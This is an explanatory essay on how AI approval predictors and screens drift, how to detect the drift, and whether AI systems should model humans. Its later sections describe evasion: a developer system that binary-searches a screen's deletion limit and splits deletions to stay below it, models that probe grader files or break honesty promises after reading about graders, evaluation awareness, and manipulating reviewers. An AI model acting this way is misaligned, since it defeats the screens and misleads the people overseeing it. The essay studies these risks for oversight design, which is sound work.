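An approval predictor learns from people's past verdicts, so it can become less accurate even if nobody alters it. Researchers call this drift. Suppose a company's predictor agreed with its reviewers on 95% of proposed changes in January but only 90% in June. The drop could have at least four causes, which require different fixes.

| What changed | Example | What the predictor needs |
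|---|---|---|
| People's standards | Reviewers who used to accept code without tests now reject it, because agents usually write tests | New verdicts on familiar kinds of change |
| The outputs | The process starts writing its own training data, which it never did in January | New kinds of change to learn from, with verdicts |
| The reviewers, through the system | Reviewers see the predictor's verdict first and gradually adopt its blind spots | Verdicts from people who haven't seen its verdicts, and a decision about whose count |
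| The rules | From Monday, a new contract forbids any training on support chats | A new written policy |

The first two are easy to confuse, because both can change the share of outputs that people approve:

share approved = P(output₁) · P(approve | output₁) + P(output₂) · P(approve | output₂) + …

If the process starts producing different outputs, the first factor in each term changes. The old verdicts are still correct, but too few of them concern the outputs that now matter. If reviewers raise their standards, the second factor changes and the old verdicts are out of date. Adding new examples without removing the old ones then teaches the predictor a mixture of the two standards.

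### Rising standards

The best evidence that people's standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. About 17% of these votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes both early and late in the period for a direct comparison.

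A change in who voted can't explain the increase in harshness, because the same voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Harder questions might explain some of it. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the questions' language, subject and difficulty, but their data did not include the questions themselves. They also couldn't tell whether voters expected more or had become better at spotting flaws.

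People's choices between the two answers hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This kind of drift should therefore do little harm to a ranker but could seriously affect a screen. A company might be able to keep its old comparisons and replace only its yes/no labels.

Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in verdicts from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on pairs that did. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could keep a fixed set of old changes and have reviewers judge some of them every month. If approval of the old changes falls from 80% to 74%, the reviewers have become stricter, and their strictness probably accounts for about six points of any fall in approval of new changes. The company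 may still want its screen to follow the stricter standard, since users may now need more than they did before.

Some changes of mind are noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions within about two weeks and saw some cases repeatedly. People changed their answers to the repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. For the participants with the least stable answers and decision patterns, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they made more decisions.

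Others came to rely more heavily on whatever they considered most important, such as the years of life a transplant would add. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better labels, or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which happened from people's choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

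### Stale reward models

Most evidence about changing outputs comes from training with reward models. A reward model typically learns from comparisons between a starting model's answers, then scores a trained model whose answers are less and less like them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting loss as a generalization gap. In terms of accuracy, that is

gap = accuracy on outputs like the training data − accuracy on the trained model's outputs

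Predicted approval can differ from actual approval even if the reward model is never exploited, because the labels don't cover the new outputs.

One remedy makes better use of old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model and gives more weight to old examples that resemble what the trained model now produces. In the simplest case, the weight of an output is

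weight = P(output | current model) / P(output | starting model)

If 2% of the starting model's proposals concerned caching and 10% of the current model's do, old verdicts on caching count five times as much. Retraining the approval model after every update would be slow, but retraining it only occasionally still clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. If the starting model never produced anything like the new outputs, there are no relevant verdicts to reweight, and people have to judge the new outputs themselves.

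Recent feedback can also become outdated as training continues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty reward functions and then used them to train new systems from scratch in simulations. The new systems did nearly as well as possible at controlling traffic, managing blood glucose and responding to a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A company that retrains its predictor and then runs its development process ten times as long may be relying on labels for outputs the process no longer produces.

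Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains a coding model on users' reactions and produces a new version every five hours. For its code-suggestion model, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data on it. One new version of that model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor uses these reactions to train the coding models themselves, not a separate screening model, but its schedule shows that retraining can be very fast if quick clicks are good enough as labels, since considered verdicts take much longer to collect.

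Approval clicks from users may also become scarcer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When an automated screen replaces an approval prompt, the user no longer provides a label, so developers will increasingly have to pay for reviews they once got free. The work is also changing. Anthropic estimates from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. This suggests that labels from autumn 2025 describe somewhat different work, though it doesn't measure any predictor's accuracy.

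### Rules that change overnight

If, starting Monday, a contract forbids training on support chats, every earlier approval of such training becomes misleading at once. A predictor trained on 1,000 such approvals will still predict approval after a few refusals.

One possible response is to give old labels less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this for a method that trains language models directly on people's comparisons. The researchers simulated changes in opinion, for instance by switching from American survey answers to German or Japanese ones. Discounting old labels worked better than treating all labels equally when opinions changed a lot, and did no worse when opinions stayed the same.

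Discounting is still a poor way to handle a new contract. Suppose a company collects the same number of labels every week, and each week's labels count 10% less than the next week's. After n weeks under the new rule, the new labels have a share of the total weight equal to

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% after one week and doesn't pass 50% until the seventh. Faster discounting would shorten the delay but also discard good labels on everything the contract doesn't affect.

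When law or company policy changes, a screen that applies written criteria can follow the new rule as soon as someone adds it to the prompt. A predictor trained only on labels needs a fixed rule applied before it, at least until people have relabelled the affected cases. This advice rests mostly on reasoning, because there is hardly any published evidence on how approval predictors perform after real changes of this kind.

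### Reviewers who adapt to the system

There is much better evidence that AI verdicts influence people's own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), paid annotators labeled the themes in quotations from community conversations. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first.

GPT-4 appeared far more accurate when scored against labels people chose with its help, with an F1 score of 0.79, than against labels they chose alone, where it scored 0.47. Its own labels were the same in both comparisons. A company that shows reviewers the prediction before they judge a case could therefore see agreement rise while the predictor gets worse. Detecting drift requires reviewers to judge the audited cases without seeing the prediction.

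However, people may change their verdicts because the AI has shown them something real. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a small group of reviewers who checked AI-generated video adverts. They marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when an AI judge's findings were on screen. Two reviewers who later saw the same adverts without the findings marked it as wrong in 26%. One person reviewed the adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when shown the findings and 19% when not.

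Without the AI judge's findings, that reviewer also flagged fewer scenes over time, from 25% in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20, but there was no steady decline when the findings were available. The AI judge may have helped a tired reviewer notice real faults, such as garbled text on a label. But in a separate test, slightly fewer than half of its flags were correct, so reviewers may also have copied its mistakes. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how many of the extra marks were right.

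The effect of long experience with coding agents is similarly ambiguous. The rise in approval that *Habituation at the Gate* found among reviewers of agents' code remained after adjusting for calendar time, and the typical code change had not become smaller. The study mostly attributes the rise to habit under a growing workload. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. But Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than answering every approval prompt.

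### Which preferences should count

If a company retrains its predictor on approvals that the system has influenced, it ratifies that influence. If it keeps the old approvals, it ignores whatever its reviewers have really learned. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function R judges each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a can change both the situation s and the person:

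(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probabilities that depend on a

A system that maximizes the sum of rewards now needs to know which θ should do the judging at each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates it at +100. Over three steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that always uses his initial standards will leave him alone. But if Bob already believes the theories when this second system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

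Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose standards judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had before |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on AI helping people improve their views |
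| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the AI doesn't alter how their views develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may prefer that the AI had done nothing | May allow only inaction |

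Retraining the predictor on the latest approvals is closest to real-time reward, and freezing it is closest to initial reward. Retraining it occasionally doesn't necessarily avoid lock-in either, because if the system has entrenched a person's views, that person may express the same views again.

The argument applies most directly to systems that plan over many steps to increase people's ratings. A screen that only passes or blocks does not plan this way, though the process behind it might. But a system can influence people without planning to, as when annotators adopted GPT-4's labels even though this did not benefit GPT-4.

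Mathematics alone isn't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose an AI assistant talks to reviewers about the change that keeps duplicate chats in the training data, and approval falls from 80% to 20%. The approval figures would be the same whether the assistant taught the reviewers that models memorize repeated text or frightened them with an invented leak.

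Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD far too cautious, since it would probably often recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI will change people's preferences and propose limits on how. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values. If D₀, D₁ and so on measure that conflict at each step, the system must keep

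D₀ + γ·D₁ + γ²·D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ can again give later steps less weight, and ε is the amount allowed. A permission screen that encourages hurried clicks from someone who cares deeply about privacy would increase the total. Another limit requires that people, looking back, don't regret what happened.

That second test has the same weakness as final reward, because the person looking back may approve only as a result of the influence. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, which should help. But their proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure most of these quantities in real people.

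A more modest option is to keep a group of reviewers who never see the predictor's verdicts and compare their approvals with those of reviewers who do. This approximates the "natural shifts" objective. If the groups disagree on a factual question, such as whether duplicates make leaks more likely, the company can test it. If they agree on the facts but still approve different things, someone accountable has to decide which standard to use, because the approvals alone can't settle it.

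### How long drift takes to detect

All of these repairs start with noticing that something has changed, usually through random audits. To compare agreement in two periods, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

audited cases in each. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives

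n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

A team that audits 100 cases a week needs more than four weeks to collect enough for one period, or nearly nine weeks in total if it has no earlier audits to compare with. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 93%, would take about 2,200 cases, or 22 weeks of audits, in each period.

If a development process changes its outputs every week, they will have changed four more times before the team can reliably confirm the first fall in agreement. Judging each week separately doesn't help, because comparing 100 cases with another 100 has only about a 27% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%. Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden fall. If agreement drops from 95% by one point a week for five weeks, it ends at 90% but averages 92% over those weeks. Even with 500 audits before the decline and 500 during it, the team has only about an even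 chance of noticing.

More audits would help. Reviewing 430 cases in one week takes about 72 hours at ten minutes each. But verdicts from the same week can share a cause, such as a news story that makes everyone stricter. In the Chatbot Arena data, allowing for such weekly shocks more than doubled the standard error of the main estimate. So a very large audit in one week can measure that week precisely and still estimate the trend poorly.

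When the team finds a fall, having reviewers judge the fixed set of old changes again can help explain it. Suppose they judge 100 of them and reverse 10 verdicts. Five reversals in each direction would look like ordinary inconsistency, but nine from "approve" to "reject" and one the other way would suggest a stricter standard. If reviewers reach the same verdicts as before, the outputs have probably changed.

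The team should also run the predictor on the same set in case the predictor itself has changed, which is a risk with AI services that a provider can update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings of presidential actions over 25 days. Ratings from Gemini and several Claude settings moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while their same-day differences from most other chatbots were 0.67 to 0.88 points. These chatbots could search the web during an election campaign, so a screen that judges code might be steadier. Running the predictor on 100 old changes takes minutes and needs no human verdicts.

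## The case for keeping human models out of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers would prefer powerful AI systems to have no knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give several reasons to be cautious about human models, meaning anything inside an AI system that represents what people think, want, notice or approve of. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, and wanted more research on making it safe without human models.

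They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate them, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. Human models capture the procedures. Their example of a human model is "a highly accurate ML model of human yes/no approval" of described outcomes. Making this approval predictor more accurate would not remove their concern.

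### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its owners aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about made-up cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The owners then have to decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

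For Kumar and Garrabrant, the answer depends partly on whether the system used a human model. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A design can look good and be bad. For example, a network might have a tidy map and short average journeys, but stop working whenever one interchange floods.
2. The owners judge designs by how they look, because they have no independent measure of what people really want.
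3. A system with a human model can win approval by using what it knows about people as well as what it knows about transit.
4. Bad designs that look good are sometimes easier to produce than good designs.
5. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of a good design if the system had a human model.

Suppose 20% of the designs from a system without a human model are good, and people approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is

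0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If a human model makes the bad designs more appealing, people might approve 60% of them and 95% of the good ones. The same calculation then gives 28%.

However, a human model may also improve the designs, because a system that understands passengers should plan better routes. With these approval rates, the share of good designs would have to rise from 20% to about 59% for an approved design to be as likely to be good as before. The argument shows that approval becomes weaker evidence, but not that the city is always better off with the system that knows less about people.

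Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model increases the mutual information between the system's designs and the people who audit them. But an excellent designer and an excellent auditor would also often agree, because both recognise good designs. The harmful part is the dependence that remains among designs of equal quality, such as when a system's knowledge of its auditors determines which bad designs they approve.

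The fourth step is the least certain. Writing a correct two-line bug fix is probably easier than writing a wrong one that fools an experienced reviewer, but the opposite may be true of work that nobody can evaluate. The step also depends on whether anything rewards the system for using its knowledge of people. The models Wen and colleagues trained had all learned from human text, but how much they misled people depended heavily on the reward.

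Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If an audit finds a flaw, the owners reject the design and debug the system, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the audit misses. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that optimises against its own human model. The difference would shrink if a company tested thousands of variants a week against an automatic screen.

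### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that ordinary programming errors are more dangerous in a system that models what people care about. A bug that reverses the objective of a system that solves abstract puzzles will make it fail to solve them, but the same bug in a system that satisfies people's preferences may make it do what they most dislike.

An error in a system that has learned human preferences can make it pursue what people dislike. This has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model on a reward learned from people's judgments. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. Raters had been told to give sexually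 explicit passages very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI's researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The same bug would be easier to spot in a screen. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, a reversed screen would pass the 288 it should have flagged and block the other 9,712, so somebody would notice almost immediately.

Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier, because a system can use it to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system that models people is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. For example, the approval predictor a company uses to find good changes that reviewers will accept can also find bad changes that they will accept.

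Another risk is that others can threaten a system that acts on people's values. For instance, a criminal could threaten to hurt people unless the system handed over money. This threat would have no effect on a program that only proves theorems or a predictor that only returns an estimate, so the argument applies mainly to agents that act on people's values.

The two remaining concerns are more speculative. A detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly. A predictor of quick clicks seems unlikely to raise either concern, but one that predicts what someone would conclude after a week's reflection might have to reproduce more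 of that person's thinking.

### What avoiding human models would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties with avoiding human models. A system that could prove theorems or build things atom by atom would not necessarily lead to a future people want. Someone would have to turn each vague wish into an exact specification, which would tend to leave out things people care about. Some information about people would get into the system anyway, since a transit network is built for people and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever designed them. On some tasks, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well.

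Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes the problem of usefulness in terms of information about what people want. Each bit halves the number of behaviours a system might have to choose from. If it takes 40 bits to identify the behaviour a client wants and the system has only 30, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities remain.

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah's argument relied more on oversight. If people judge only a system's results, such as whether a simulated bridge stands, their feedback may reveal little about people, but if they also judge its reasoning, they reveal a lot about how they think, which the system can learn. Avoiding human models therefore means giving up much of the oversight of a system's reasoning, which might be what stops it from reaching its answers in strange or dangerous ways.

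Shah first claimed that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, but accepted during the conversation that judging the system's reasoning gives it more information about them. Shah's rough guess was that this might add ten times as much for a physics system but only 1% more for a marketing system, which has to understand people anyway.

Garrabrant thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk and both deserved research. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. Garrabrant now thought that, with perhaps 20 years of work, people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a superintelligent system that thinks about people is helping or manipulating them.

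Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the approach that relies on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah agreed that a system without human models might be safer if it were only somewhat smarter than people. A much smarter system with goals, however, would have a reason to learn about people and might do so quickly. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

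### AI that knows only technical subjects

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a concrete version called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

Hubinger warns that a sufficiently capable STEM AI might still pursue resources in ways that conflict with people's interests. Restricting it to technical problems wouldn't be enough, because it could build other models that reason about the outside world. However, such a system might be extremely valuable if it helped to cure diseases or develop nanotechnology.

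STEM AI also can't work on making other AI systems do what people want, because its safety depends on not modeling people. Hubinger warns that STEM AI could therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

This matters for automated AI development, where making a training program run faster requires no human model but designing a customer-service model does. The boundary is close to Drexler's division between basic research and applications, so a company might use STEM AI for much of the research and keep human models for the products. But the work that could be done without human models is also the work that speeds up AI progress, which worries Hubinger.

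### A developer system without a human model, and a screen with one

A company could also have a developer system without a human model produce the designs and a separate screen with a human model decide which ones pass. The developer system then couldn't tailor bad designs to people's weaknesses. If the screen reproduced people's verdicts exactly, 69% of the transit designs it passed would be good, as in the first calculation.

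This goes against Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to model people very well or not at all. It also gives up Drexler's idea of using approval models to fill in unstated requirements. If the city forgets to ask for wheelchair access, the developer system will keep leaving it out until the screen blocks its designs, and the system will then have to find out what was wrong with them.

Every response from the screen can reveal something about the people whose judgments it learned. If a share p of outputs pass, a yes/no verdict carries on average at most

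H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when half the outputs pass and about 0.08 bits when 99% pass. Expected approvals reveal almost nothing, but a rare refusal carries about 6.6 bits. In total, 10,000 verdicts carry at most about 800 bits, as much as 100 characters of ordinary computer text.

Other responses can reveal far more. The last row below assumes that each refusal comes with a reason of about 300 characters and that English text carries about one bit per character, a common rough estimate.

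| What the developer system receives | Maximum information from 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Pass or block, with 99% passing | 800 bits |
| Pass or block, with 50% passing | 10,000 bits |
| Predicted approval as a whole percentage | 67,000 bits |
| Pass or block, with 99% passing and a reason for each refusal | 31,000 bits |

The real amounts would be lower because part of each response concerns the design rather than the people, and the developer system learns nothing from a verdict it could already predict. Giving no reasons would cut the maximum in the last row by about 97%, but the developer system would then have to guess what to change.

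A few bits of information about a screen can be enough to defeat it. Suppose a screen escalates any change that deletes more than a certain number of files, somewhere between 1 and 1,024. A developer system can find the exact limit in ten attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, which halves the possibilities. It can then split a large deletion into pieces that stay below the limit.

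Ten bits are far too few to describe how to mislead a reviewer, but they are enough to identify the best of 1,024 methods that a system already has. Similarly, if a company keeps whichever of 1,024 developer systems has the highest pass rate, its choice carries at most ten bits, but the chosen system may contain an elaborate way of getting bad work approved. Limiting the information in verdicts therefore protects a screen best when the developer system starts out knowing little about people.

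### Developer systems that learned from human text

The leading AI developers' systems in 2026 are language models, which have already learned a lot about what people approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. To produce the kind of AI they wanted, one without human models, a company would have to remove the relevant knowledge from a language model or prevent the model from learning it.

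Filtering training data can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and further training did not easily bring it out.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes, using medicine as a harmless test case. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of their largest filtered model with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for a model trained with whole documents removed. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical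 exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering became more effective as models got larger, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

Knowledge of what people approve of would be much harder to remove from training data than knowledge of medicine, because it appears throughout news, fiction, advice and ordinary conversation. A model may learn it even from small traces. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A filter strict enough to remove knowledge of human approval might leave little except equations and code, and code often has comments about what users want.

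A company could instead remove only documents about how people review, grade and monitor AI systems. That is closer in scope to the medical filter, and it would remove the knowledge most useful for getting past a screen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different practice at Beam's developer, which removes duplicates, personal data and sexual content. This limits what the model knows about particular people but not about reviewers.

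Documents about evaluators can affect how models behave. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy read the reverse. It mattered that the grader and the leaders disagreed, because a model that reads only about the grader might reasonably infer that its developers want the same thing.

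Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But they suggest that a developer system could act on what it has read about a company's screen, even if its instructions never mention the screen.

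A model can infer what evaluators want even when the documents and instructions leave them out. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The o3 versions also looked for the grader or opened its files in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal such behaviour.

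Models seem to become more aware of evaluation as they are trained. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that similar o3 versions showed awareness of being tested 2% of the time early in a training run and 20.6% late in it. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

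Researchers disagree about how worrying it is when a model reasons about how a situation is graded or overseen, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call "metagaming" in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show it. The same post quotes the researchers' own view that metagaming is often useful and harmless in itself, but that a model must be capable of it to get around monitoring. A developer system that asks what the tests will check may only be trying to understand a vague request.

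Some researchers propose giving AI systems better models of humans. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour in order to interpret their feedback. For example, if reviewers approved a customer-service model because they wrongly believed that the tests covered old order numbers, a system with a model of that belief could discount their approval. The same information would let a dishonest system identify leaks that the reviewers would miss, so whether the proposal works depends on how the system has learned to use that information.

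A company can still make its own screen harder to learn by storing the screen's prompt, cut-offs and past verdicts where developer agents can't read them, and by keeping them out of the training data for later models. This secrecy makes the screen harder for outsiders to check, and protects it less with every verdict the agents receive. It also can't hide general facts about people, such as that they get tired and rarely finish long files.

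An audit can be independent even when the developer system understands people, if some of the checks don't depend on how its work looks to them. A city could simulate its transit network with random interchanges closed, and a company could plant fake addresses in its training data and try to extract them from the finished model. A persuasive description of the work would not change either result. But people still have to decide what to measure, and a system that understands them may be able to predict what they will leave out.
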